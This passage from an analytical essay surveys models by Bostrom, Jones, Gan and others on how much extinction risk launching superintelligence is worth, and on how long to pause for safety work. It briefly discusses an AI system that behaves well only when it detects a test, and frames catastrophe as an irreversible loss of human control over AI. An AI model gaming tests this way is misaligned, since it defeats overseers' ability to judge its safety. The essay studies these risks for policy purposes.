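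Older people have more reason to hurry than younger people. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with 10 years left would gain life expectancy if the extinction risk were below 67 percent, but someone with 60 years left would gain only if it were below 25 percent. If AI gave both of them 1,400 years, their cut-offs would be 99 and 96 percent, and they would hardly disagree about whether to launch. They could still disagree about when, since the younger person has more time to wait for a safer AI.

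Bostrom expects the sick, the poor and the miserable to prefer an early launch partly because their present lives are worse, so they have less to lose. Jones reaches the same conclusion about the poor, reasoning that extra consumption is worth more to them.

Many philosophers and economists think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours developing AI sooner, because the worst off have the most to gain and the old and the sick may die before a later, safer launch. He adds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, and so less time to wait, even though their populations are younger. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years, and it narrows but does not close when we compare average remaining years across whole populations.

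His argument also depends on what makes a person badly off. Treating people with few years left as worse off gives the old extra weight and strengthens the case for speed, while treating people who have lived few years as worse off gives the young extra weight and weakens it. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic disease, which will kill each of them at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let either of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the drug just from having lived for less time.

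On the "full cup" view, people gain little from living far beyond about seventy, which would justify a much longer delay. The old would have little to gain or lose from AI, while the young might lose the years they would otherwise have had. Bostrom suspects that this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

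Bostrom weights people according to how their lives would go without AI. A prioritarian could instead weight them according to how their lives actually turn out. If AI kills everyone, the worst-off people will be the children who die at five or ten, after shorter lives than almost anyone has today. On this view, giving priority to the worse off is a reason for caution.

### Would AI bring the cure, and would nothing else?

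Bostrom's main figure assumes that AI will bring rejuvenation, but doubts about this lower the cut-off less than one might expect. A life of 1,400 years is 35 times as long as an ordinary remaining life, so even a small chance of it raises the average considerably. If successful AI had only a 10 percent chance of extending lives that far, and otherwise left them unchanged, the cut-off would still be 77 percent. With a 1 percent chance, it would be 25 percent. If rejuvenation were certain but arrived 20 years after the launch, the cut-off would be about 95 percent.

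Averages also don't show who gets the treatment. One LessWrong reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggested that perhaps only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live for 1,400 years. The average gain would then be less than five hours per person, and the cut-off would be about 1 in 80,000. If a tenth of humanity got the treatment, the average life expectancy would again justify a risk of up to 77 percent, but nine people in ten would face that risk without living any longer.

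The chance that ordinary medicine would find the same cure matters a great deal. If s is the chance that it does so in time for people alive today, the cut-off becomes

(1 − s) × 97 percent.

The cut-off is 49 percent if s is 50 percent, and just under 10 percent if s is 90 percent. Another reader complained that Bostrom models progress in AI safety in great detail but never estimates this chance. Bostrom does say that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence.

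On the forum, Bostrom expected less from the alternatives, partly because longevity research has moved slowly so far. Cryonics, which preserves the dead in the hope that later technology can revive them, may already work, but hardly anyone signs up for it. He also thought that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, and took this as a reason to pause as late as possible. If so, launching now and never launching are not the only options, because society could use weaker AI for medicine while holding back superintelligence.

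In the formula, the only possible failure is that everyone dies. A forum reader pointed out that AI might instead leave many people in permanent servitude, perhaps to whoever controls it. If some failures are worse than death, the cut-off is lower. On the other hand, Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. People could then tolerate a higher chance of losing control of AI than the extinction cut-off suggests.

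### Doubling a life on a coin flip

Someone who cares only about the expected number of years should be indifferent between 40 more years for certain and a coin flip between 80 more years and immediate death. Bostrom concedes that few people would take this bet, and that they might refuse it even if it came with an extra $10,000 or another year of life. Extra years of life therefore have diminishing returns, as extra dollars do. These diminishing returns apply to the gains from lower mortality, even though the curvature of utility from consumption does not.

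In his later models, Bostrom therefore includes a curvature for years of life, which he sets at 0.26 based on research in health economics. On its own, this lowers the launch-now-or-never cut-off only from 97 to 93 percent. But someone with this curvature would still accept a 40 percent risk of immediate death to double their remaining life. The next table shows what risk more cautious people should accept if a utility function of the same form describes them.

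| Highest risk of death accepted to live 80 years instead of 40 | Cut-off for 60 years | Cut-off for 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 97% |
| 40% | 26% | 93% |
| 10% | 6% | 42% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 5% |

People's feelings about the coin flip therefore matter far more than whether AI would give them 1,000 years or 2,000. Estimates from choices about ordinary lifespans are also an uncertain guide to the last column, because 1,400 years is far outside anyone's experience.

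The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that ordinary people would accept risks anywhere near Bostrom's figures. If you asked the average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he expects they would dismiss the question as crazy rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. This is a guess, since he cites no survey, and refusing to consider the question does not show that they would accept no risk. To the objection that people misunderstand their own interests, he replies that acting on it would be paternalism, and he does not favour the kind that gives people very long lives at a 95 percent risk of killing everyone.

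### Children, and the future of humanity

In the surgery analogy, only the patient can die, whereas if AI kills everyone, nobody is left to have children. Many people care about that for reasons unrelated to their own life expectancy.

Bostrom considers concern for relatives. An old woman who would benefit from an early launch might prefer a later one for her grandchild's sake. But the grandchild might prefer an earlier one for her grandmother's sake, and he thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that this covers only people who are already alive. He himself cares about future generations, and Bostrom's analysis leaves that preference out.

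In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the user habryka argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tenuous chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom's formula supports this, since it implies that a generation with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of gaining 1,400-year lives should accept a 3.3 percent risk of extinction. If thirty generations in a row took that risk, humanity would have little more than a one in three chance of surviving.

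Bostrom replied that he was not defending the person-affecting view as correct. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics, and compares it to one caucus in a "moral parliament". He also argued that voters and governments do far more for present citizens than for people who might live in future millennia. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Most politicians, he wrote, would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if the people now alive could live happily until they died.

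Evidence about what people want is mixed. Another commenter cited falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues. Participants in that study did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. But people who choose not to have children may still want humanity to continue.

Even a moderate concern for later generations could justify a much longer delay. One reader reprogrammed Bostrom's timing model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to help ensure that future generations exist. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. They would still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

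Another thought experiment tests whether a chance that everyone dies is the same as the certain death of part of the population. Bostrom writes that one can read the probability of doom as the expected share of people who die. In his simple model, a 97 percent chance of extinction is therefore equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. A forum reader called the second deal horrible, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing technology to advance, and that the second deal has more unequal results. Both differences may matter, but his simple model includes neither.

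### Who agreed to the operation?

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but AI developers do not ask everyone whose lives they may be risking. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that is starting to lift and asks the passenger, who is travelling with two close relatives, whether to try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. The example shows a driver seeking consent, but it is little help in deciding how much risk AI is worth, because five minutes is a trivial reward beside centuries of life.

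In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström complains that the paper never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring it from everyone would amount to a ban on superintelligence, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. On the forum, Jan Kulveit similarly objected that the analysis ignores the patient's preferences and leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that patients who make their own decisions can still use an analysis of the odds, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it doesn't give any company or government the right to take the risk on everyone else's behalf.

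A further problem with majority consent is that the gamble favors older people. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's life at a 30 percent risk of extinction. People with fewer than about 47 years left would gain life expectancy, and people with more would lose it. The average person has about 40 years left, so adults voting in their own interest could approve a launch that lowered the life expectancy of most children, who would have no vote.

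## How long a delay is worth it if waiting makes AI safer?

Most of the cut-offs so far come from a choice between launching AI now and never launching it. But many people who ask for a delay want to launch AI later, once researchers have made it safer. How long to wait depends mainly on the safety progress rate, k, which is the proportional yearly fall in extinction risk from waiting. If k is 0.1, a 20 percent risk falls to about 18 percent after one year, 12 percent after five and 7 percent after ten.

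### What a year of lost growth costs

Jones never puts a price on a year's delay, but we can calculate one from his one-off model. Suppose, as in his growth-only case, that successful AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year and that the effective discount rate is 2 percent. If society launches now, expected welfare is (1 − p₀) × V. If it waits, people first live through another year of 2 percent growth and then face the remaining risk, p₁. Expected welfare is then

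Y + (1 − p₁) × V₁,

where Y is the value of the year of waiting and V₁ is the present value of a good future that begins a year late. The year is worthwhile if this sum exceeds (1 − p₀) × V. The table gives the result for a starting risk of 5 percent, with all values in years of today's consumption.

| Curvature γ | V | Y | V₁ | Waiting beats launching now if risk falls below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
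| 1 (log) | 550.0 | 5.95 | 540.1 | 4.4% |
| 2 | 341.7 | 5.95 | 335.1 | 4.9% |

With γ = 2, a one-year delay has to lower the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point to be worthwhile (k = 0.02). With log utility, the delay has to lower it by about two thirds of a point (k = 0.14).

A one-year delay loses little at γ = 2, partly because people who are already comfortable gain little from faster growth. The delay also gives them a year of life that they might have lost with an immediate launch. At a 5 percent risk, that extra year offsets almost half of the expected loss from slower growth when γ = 2, but only 8 percent with log utility. The earlier rough estimates of 0.3 and one percentage point left out the extra year, discounting and any benefits after 40 years.

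A starting risk of 5 percent is slightly above Jones's cut-off for γ = 2, so never launching is a little better than launching now. Never launching is also better than launching in a year, unless the risk has fallen below about 4.8 percent by then. Launching in a year can therefore be better than launching now but still worse than never launching.

If successful AI also halved background mortality, a one-year delay would have to reduce extinction risk further to be worth it, to about 4.4 percent with γ = 2 or 4.0 percent with log utility.

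### Pausing before a danger that builds up

Houlden also adds pauses to his version of the running-time model, where the danger builds up over time. He assumes that AI raises growth to 30 percent a year and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, and that the economy still grows by 2 percent a year during a pause.

He first considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly hazard to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. He finds that the pause raises welfare only when utility is weakly curved and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the hazard to 0.9 percent. The gain is at most 3.27 percent of the value of the future. In the other cases, welfare falls by around 0.4 percent.

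He then lets the planner choose how long to pause, with each year of waiting cutting the hazard by 10 or 20 percent. In his original table, the best pause was five years in one case, which cut the hazard to 0.6 percent, and 13 years in another, which cut it to 0.27 percent. He found no pause worthwhile for the more sharply curved utility functions.

In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind this table. The code selected pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones, without checking whether a very different length would be better. His new code finds that a pause is best in some cases where the table shows no pause, but he left the old table in the post.

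The correction matters because the original result seemed to mean that people with sharply curved utility, who should be the most cautious about AI, had no reason to pause. His stated assumptions imply that they do have one. With γ = 2, a 2 percent discount rate and a hazard that falls by 10 percent a year, the best pause is about 14 years and adds roughly 1 percent to the value of the future. Even a six-month pause gives a small gain on these assumptions, so his results for short pauses also need checking.

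### When should people alive today stop waiting?

For people alive today, the main cost of waiting is that some of them will die before AI can lengthen their lives. Bostrom builds his timing model around this cost. It uses the mortality rates from his launch-now-or-never model, 2.5 percent a year before AI and about 0.07 percent afterwards, and lets the extinction risk fall with time:

p(t) = p₀ × e^(−kt).

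To find the best launch date, we can ask whether it is worth waiting a little longer. Let C be the value of the life that follows a successful launch. If q1 is the quality of that life, m1 its yearly mortality and ρ the rate of pure time preference, then C = q1/(m1 + ρ). Launching now is worth (1 − p) × C. For each extra year of waiting, measured at the margin:

- people gain a year of ordinary life, worth q0;
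- the risk falls by kp, which is worth kp × C;
- some people die and the others must wait longer for the benefits, which together cost (m0 + ρ) × (1 − p) × C.

They should launch once the cost is at least as large as the two gains. Rearranging gives the stopping rule, which is to launch as soon as

p ≤ [m0 + ρ − (ρ + m1) × q0/q1] / (ρ + m0 + k).

If waiting does not make AI safer (k = 0) and there is no time preference (ρ = 0), the rule reduces to the 97 percent cut-off for launching now or never. Any safety progress lowers the cut-off, because people can then choose to launch later. The table shows how far it falls when the starting risk is 50 percent, there is no time preference, and life after AI is longer but no better than life now.

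| Safety progress rate k | Launch once risk is at or below | Wait from a 50% risk | Share of people who die of ordinary causes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | none | none |
| 0.03 | 44% | 4.1 years | 10% |
| 0.08 | 23% | 9.6 years | 21% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years | 21% |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 4.8 years | 11% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.9 years | 5% |

The best delay is longest when AI safety improves at a moderate rate. When k, the yearly rate at which the risk falls, is 0.01, a year's delay cuts a 50 percent risk by only half a percentage point. In that year 2.5 percent of people die, half of whom would have lived to benefit from an immediate launch, so waiting does more harm than good. When k is 0.1, the year cuts the risk by about five points and is clearly worthwhile. Each further year reduces the risk by less, and after nine and a half years the reduction no longer outweighs the deaths. When k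 is 0.5, people should wait until the risk is much lower, but it reaches that level in half the time.

A more attractive future hardly shortens the wait, because it gives people more reason to launch soon but also more reason to avoid extinction. Even if life after AI were infinitely good, people should not launch at a risk above m0/(m0 + k) when ρ is zero, which is 20 percent for k = 0.1. If AI would add only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk for k = 0.1 falls to under 7 percent, and the wait starting from a 50 percent risk grows to 20 years.

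In a fuller version, Bostrom adds a 3 percent discount rate and assumes that life after AI is twice as good and that extra years of life have diminishing returns. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls each year by a tenth of its current level, the best delay is 8.4 years, which leaves about a 21 percent chance that everyone dies. Waiting longer would no longer benefit people alive today, but the remaining risk may be far above what they would consider safe.

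The exact launch date matters less than the decision to wait. With k at 0.1 and ρ at zero, launching immediately at a 50 percent risk gives a life expectancy of 700 years. The best delay, nine and a half years, raises that to 899 years, and waiting five or 15 years would still give about 866.

These waits are probably too short, because the model's death rate is about three times the real one. Using the actual rate of 0.8 percent a year lowers the rule's initial bar for k = 0.1 from 19 percent to about 7 percent. The bar would rise as the people now alive aged, but the wait starting from a 50 percent risk would still exceed nine and a half years.

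Other dangers also build up while people wait, a cost that Damon Binder's 2021 model of AI deployment sets against the risk of launching.

### Hurrying towards AI and then pausing

Safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Until a system is capable enough to launch, researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once they have that system, they can test it under controlled conditions, adjust it and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at this point, followed by slower gains as researchers run out of easy problems.

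His multiphase model turns this into a schedule. One version, for a world in which the system already exists, looks like this.

| Stage of work on the real system | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Share of starting risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 70% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 52% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 40% |
| Very slow progress | unlimited | 2% | keeps falling slowly |

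With the discounting and diminishing returns from his fuller version, launching immediately is best if the starting risk is 1 percent. The best pause is 3.6 months at 5 percent, 1.3 years at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years at 80 percent or above.

Pauses of these lengths end exactly when the productive stages end. Pausing is worthwhile only while researchers are learning quickly, so Bostrom's finding that a short pause is best follows largely from his choice of a short productive stage. If that stage lasted five years, the best pauses could be much longer. He gives plausible reasons to expect a productive stage, but no evidence about how long it would last.

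The best length for a pause also depends on the background death rate. If that rate doubled as systems approached superintelligence, perhaps because they spread new weapons, the best pause for a 20 percent starting risk would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months. If medicine instead cut ordinary mortality to the level Bostrom expects after AI, the best pause for a 50 percent risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

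If society can also speed up the earlier stage, launching sooner can be worth a higher risk. Suppose that a system capable enough to launch is ten years away by default, that safety work lowers a 50 percent risk by 5 percent a year until then, and that the schedule in the table applies afterwards. If society could build the system at once, it should do so, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, almost nine years before the system would otherwise have been ready. Bostrom calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch would be about 26 percent, compared with 16 percent if society let the ten years pass and then took the same pause. In this calculation, getting the benefits earlier justifies the extra ten percentage points of risk.

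However, the model leaves out a major danger of hurrying. In the model, moving faster raises the risk only because developers lose the safety research they would have done in the skipped years. A rushed project might also cut corners, or leave governments and security teams unprepared. Bostrom thinks the arrival date of such systems is hard to change because it depends on technical difficulty and competition. He expects company leaders and policymakers to have more control over the pause that follows.

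### Letting tests decide the date

Unlike in the models above, people in Bostrom's safety-testing model don't know the risk they face. When the system is first built, its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Safety work then lowers the risk on the same kind of schedule as before, and developers run a test each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. The probability that a system fails a test equals its current risk, so a system with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time.

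Developers update their estimate after every test. With the schedule in the table above, the first test comes after about ten weeks, when the average estimate has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. If the system passes, the estimate drops to about 24 percent, and if it fails, it rises to about 64 percent. A single test therefore does little to distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, but repeated failures show that a system is very dangerous.

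The best plan is now a rule for responding to test results, because no single date suits every system. With this schedule, developers would wait 1.4 years on average if the starting risk was really 1 percent, and 8.9 years if it was 99 percent. Bostrom compares plans like this with the best fixed pause developers could choose without tests, across eight scenarios that include these three.

| Scenario | Average wait, no tests → tests | Average risk at launch, no tests → tests |
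|---|---|---|
| System exists now; later progress 5% a year | 3.9 → 5.1 years | 22.9% → 20.6% |
| System exists now; later progress 10% a year | 6.3 → 4.2 years | 15.4% → 16.9% |
| System five years away; progress 10% a year before and later | 1.5 → 3.0 years | 15.1% → 11.5% |

Testing can lengthen or shorten the average delay. In the middle row, it slightly raises the average risk at launch because developers stop holding back systems that keep passing tests. Expected welfare rises in all eight scenarios, but by at most 3.6 percent. Bostrom attributes the small gains to the infrequent and fairly insensitive tests he assumes.

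The benefit also depends on whether developers would postpone a launch after a bad test result, and on whether the tests show how the system will behave once launched. A system that behaved well only when it detected a test would pass even if it were dangerous, and each pass would wrongly make developers more confident.

### Limiting both the danger and the delay

A regulator may want to write the rules before learning how fast safety research works. Gan asks when a regulator can guarantee in advance both that the danger will never exceed a set level and that development will never fall too far behind schedule.

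His model follows a leading laboratory from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months. The laboratory doubles its compute every six months and initially gives half of it to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model. At the usual level of effort, each month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

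Without extra safety work, the risk of catastrophe over the 18 months is 75 percent. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which would not necessarily kill everyone. About three quarters of this risk comes in the last three months, when capability rises fastest.

The regulator promises to keep the hazard below about 4.9 percent a month for three leading companies together, or 1.6 percent each. It also promises to delay each level of capability by no more than 12 months, the time Gan allows before a rival could catch up.

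In the policy he studies most closely, the laboratory first puts all its compute into safety research for a year, without developing more capable AI. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can follow the original development path with one eighth of its compute instead of half. It puts the other seven eighths into safety research until it completes the path, 30 months after the start.

Whether this works depends on what Gan calls the productivity bound, the lowest productivity of safety research that the regulator cannot rule out. Both promises can be kept only if the bound is at least 69 percent of the productivity in his standard scenario. Learning first leaves a catastrophe risk of 8 percent if research productivity is exactly 69 percent of that level, and 2 percent if it matches the standard scenario.

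Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, but they lose only 13 percent of the value of services over five years, because most of that value comes near the end, after compute has grown and better models have made it more useful. The five-year figure understates the loss to a company that needs revenue in the first two years.

If the regulator could rule out any productivity below that of the standard scenario, it could keep both promises and reduce the loss of services over five years to 4.1 percent. The laboratory would learn for seven and a half months, then use 21 percent of its compute for capability research, 40 percent for safety research and 39 percent for customers. The risk would be 8 percent rather than 2 percent, because the laboratory would do only as much safety research as the promises require.

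If safety research is too slow, no policy can meet both the hazard limit and the 30-month deadline. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the limit, so research must halve it nearly six times. At standard productivity, with all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. Meeting the limit within 30 months therefore becomes impossible if productivity falls below 57 percent of the standard value. Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work between 57 and 69 percent.

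A fixed limit on danger leads to longer delays when safety research is slow. If the laboratory slows down just enough to stay within Gan's limit, it falls 12 months behind at standard research productivity, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. Under Bostrom's rule for existing people, once progress is slow enough, people should launch despite the danger because waiting would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Two governments that agreed safety research was failing could therefore reach opposite conclusions about delay if one wanted to limit the risk and the other wanted to maximize life expectancy.

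### Is it better to pause early or late?

Gan also tests Bostrom's argument for pausing late. He compares starting dates for a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves its compute from capability research to safety research. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results never go out of date, the laboratory should pause at the beginning, which lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent.

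Waiting to pause helps only if later research is more productive and earlier research loses some of its value. Suppose that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the 18 months and that half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then. The best time to pause is then just after month nine. An immediate pause lowers the risk by 45 percentage points, to 30 percent, and waiting until the best time lowers it by another three, to 27 percent.

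Starting a pause too late is a more serious mistake. When productivity is constant, a short safety pause that begins after about month 17 raises the total risk. By then the existing model is dangerous to keep running, and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. Following the "slow to berth" advice therefore requires knowing how close advanced AI is, and in Gan's scenario the laboratory covers the upper half of the capability range in only three months.

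### The missing measurement

Like the 75 percent risk, the productivity of safety research in Gan's scenario rests on forecasters' judgment. The AI Futures Project judged that a system of outside safety assessments would lower the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve that reduction, which gives the 8.3 percent a month. If the forecasters had said 60 percent instead of 40, the same method would have given about 3.6 percent a month.

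If the risk falls by 8.3 percent a month, k is about 1, and the risk drops by almost two thirds in a year. Bostrom's tables run from no progress to a fall of 99 percent a year, and he does not say which rate is most likely. Houlden's 10 and 20 percent are also assumptions. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. He thinks Amodei's claim that current models make this research far more productive is a reason for optimism but does not give regulators a number they could use.

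Such a measurement would be difficult. Researchers can count how often a model deceives its users or breaks rules in a test, and see whether a new training method makes these failures rarer. To estimate k from the result, they would also have to know how the failures relate to the chance of extinction, and whether the method will still work on stronger models. The second factor alone can determine whether a policy is feasible. In Gan's model, if half of safety knowledge loses its value as capability rises, a year of learning first is no longer enough to keep both promises, even at standard productivity.

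There may also be no single value of k, because progress depends on how people use the delay. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that moves its compute from capability research to safety research during a pause learns more than four times as fast as one that uses all its compute to serve customers.

A wrong guess about k in either direction can lower life expectancy. Suppose the starting risk is 50 percent and people commit to a delay of nine and a half years because they believe k is 0.1. If k is really 0.01, their life expectancy is 611 years, compared with 700 if they had launched at once. If they launch at once because they believe k is 0.01 and it is really 0.1, their life expectancy is 700 years, compared with 899 if they had waited. People who chose to wait could still change course if they noticed that the risk was hardly falling, but nobody yet knows how to observe that.

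## How do discounting and future generations change the answer?

A delay requires people to give something up now, while much of what it protects lies far in the future. In Jones's and Bostrom's models, caring more about the future only sometimes means we should accept less extinction risk. Whether it does depends on why later years count for less, whether people not yet born count at all, and how many of them there will be.

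### Three reasons to count the future for less

Economists give later benefits less weight for three reasons. Pure time preference (ρ) discounts welfare merely because it comes later. People will probably be richer in the future, so an extra dollar will do them less good. They may also die before the benefit arrives.

Economists often add the first two to get a discount rate for money, ρ + γg, where g is the growth rate of consumption. If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 2 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the rate is 5 percent, and $1,000 in 40 years is worth $135 today. Discounting lives at this rate would be a mistake, because an extra year of life is worth no less to the rich than to the poor.

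Jones avoids this mistake because his utility function already allows for growing wealth. Jones defines the effective discount rate as

R = ρ − b + m,

where b is the birth rate and m is background mortality. Deaths raise R because fewer people remain to enjoy later years, and births lower it because they add new people. He sets ρ − b at 1 percent and m at 1 percent, so R is 2 percent. If births balance deaths at 1 percent a year, pure time preference is therefore 2 percent. Bostrom also models the chance of death separately, so his discount rate measures only impatience.

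How much people discount their own future is a matter of taste, but applying the same discount rate across generations makes people count for less because they are born later. At 2 percent a year, someone living 200 years from now counts for about one fifty-fifth as much as someone alive today. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) notes that utilitarians usually reject this kind of discounting, although they may have to compromise if their actions could affect infinitely many people.

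### When the discount rate cancels

The discount rate cancels in Jones's running-time model because an extra year of AI improves every later year by the same amount and puts every later year at the same risk. The best choice in the model is therefore the same whether someone cares about the next 20 years or the next 20,000.

The one-off choice between adopting AI and never adopting it is different, because ordinary growth would make people richer anyway. If γ is 2, infinite consumption would at first add one unit of wellbeing a year to the 6 that people already have. Without AI, ordinary growth would raise those 6 units to 6.5 after 35 years and 6.9 after 115 years. By then AI would add only 0.1 units a year, while extinction would take away 6.9.

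Looking further ahead makes the gamble less attractive. When Jones lowers the effective discount rate from 2 to 0.55 percent, the risk cut-off falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. For γ = 3, it falls from 2.6 to 0.9 percent. Close to log utility, it hardly moves, from 93 to 91 percent, because people are still far from the highest possible wellbeing. As the discount rate approaches zero, so does the cut-off, and no risk of extinction is worth taking even for infinite wealth. Jones compares this result to the argument in William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*.

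### Why longer lives reverse the result

If successful AI also halves mortality, caring more about the future raises the cut-off instead of lowering it. The same change in discounting raises it from 30 to 91 percent for γ = 2 and from 27 to 91 percent for γ = 3.

In Jones's baseline, halving mortality makes the future worth a third more. With less discounting, halving mortality lowers the effective discount rate, R, from 0.55 to 0.05 percent. The future is then worth 2,000 undiscounted years instead of 182, or eleven times as much, so a planner would accept AI that halves mortality even if the chance of survival were only one in eleven.

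Most of those 2,000 years belong to people who do not exist yet. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so when the death rate halves, the population grows forever. If births and deaths balance today at 1 percent, the population then grows by half a percent a year. After 1,000 years there are about 150 times as many people as now, or more than a trillion, and 61 percent of the value of the future still lies ahead. The 91 percent cut-off depends heavily on this endless growth.

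Jones offers another example to show that permanent growth is not essential. The same number of people, N, are born each year, each lives for LE years, and nobody discounts the future. Welfare in a typical year is then

W = (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c),

where δ is now the one-time risk of extinction. Doubling life expectancy doubles W if everyone survives, so a planner would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. This is still an enormous risk, but the population also doubles in this example. If people responded to longer lives by having fewer children, and the population stayed the same size, the medical gain would disappear from the sum. The same number of people would be alive each year, with the same wellbeing, and the model does not distinguish between one person who lives for 200 years and two who live for 100.

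The table compares these possibilities for γ = 2 and infinite consumption. Jones reports the cut-offs for a constant birth rate, and those in the other rows come from applying his assumptions to different populations.

| After mortality halves | Cut-off, ρ = 2% | Cut-off, ρ = 0.55% | Limit as discounting falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth rate stays at 1%, so population grows forever | 30% | 91% | 100% |
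| Number of births stays the same, so population slowly doubles | 23% | 34% | 50% |
| Births fall, so population stays the same | 7% | 3% | 0% |

People who care equally about the distant future could therefore accept almost any risk or almost none, depending on how many children they expect people to have when lives last 200 years. Economists have no data on that. It also seems odd to call the 91 percent figure a benefit of medicine, since the planner would be risking the lives of everyone alive today mainly to create a larger population later.

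### Impatience can lengthen or shorten the wait

Bostrom's 2026 timing model counts only people alive today, so population growth cannot affect it, but discounting can make the best wait longer or shorter. The table shows the best wait in years under his stopping rule, assuming a 50 percent starting risk and a safety progress rate (k) of 0.1.

| Pure time preference ρ | Life after AI no better | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
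|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| 1.5% | 10.6 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| 3% | 11.6 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.2 |

If AI makes life longer but no better, its main benefit is centuries of extra life, nearly all of them far in the future. Impatient people give those centuries little weight, so they are more reluctant to risk the next few decades for them. If AI also makes life better, delay postpones the improvement, which gives impatient people a reason to want AI sooner. Bostrom points out that this reason outweighs their reluctance if the improvement is large enough.

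It does not have to be very large. His rule implies that impatience brings the launch forward whenever

q1/q0 > 1 + (m0 − m1)/k,

where q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after AI, and m0 and m1 are the mortality rates. With k at 0.1, the ratio has to exceed only 1.24. With k at 0.03 it has to exceed 1.8, because slow safety progress calls for a launch at high risk, and impatient people are less willing to take that risk for the sake of distant years. Anyone who expects AI to end poverty and illness as well as ageing would probably put the ratio above both numbers. For them, impatience is a reason to hurry.

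These calculations assume that people discount at a constant rate. Many people instead discount the immediate future much more steeply than the distant future, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. Bostrom's example is someone who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. A constant rate could explain the hesitation only if it were around 50 percent a minute. A society that discounts hyperbolically could repeatedly set a launch date and then postpone it because the danger seemed too frightening when the day came.

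AI development could also be postponed endlessly without any inconsistency if the people in charge were always healthy adults with decades to live. Each group would have good reasons to wait, and by the time it was old, another group would have taken over. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent this, but he is more worried about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over the date.

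### When every future person counts

Bostrom's much earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, starts from the impersonal view and at first appears to make an overwhelming case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom estimates that the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second if computers could run human minds.

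These estimates are very speculative, but his conclusion does not depend on them. Galaxies last for billions of years, so delaying settlement by ten million years would lose at most about 1 percent of what is possible, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He concludes that a delay of more than ten million years would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk (the risk of extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point. A utilitarian who counts all future people equally should therefore put safety ahead of speed whenever they conflict.

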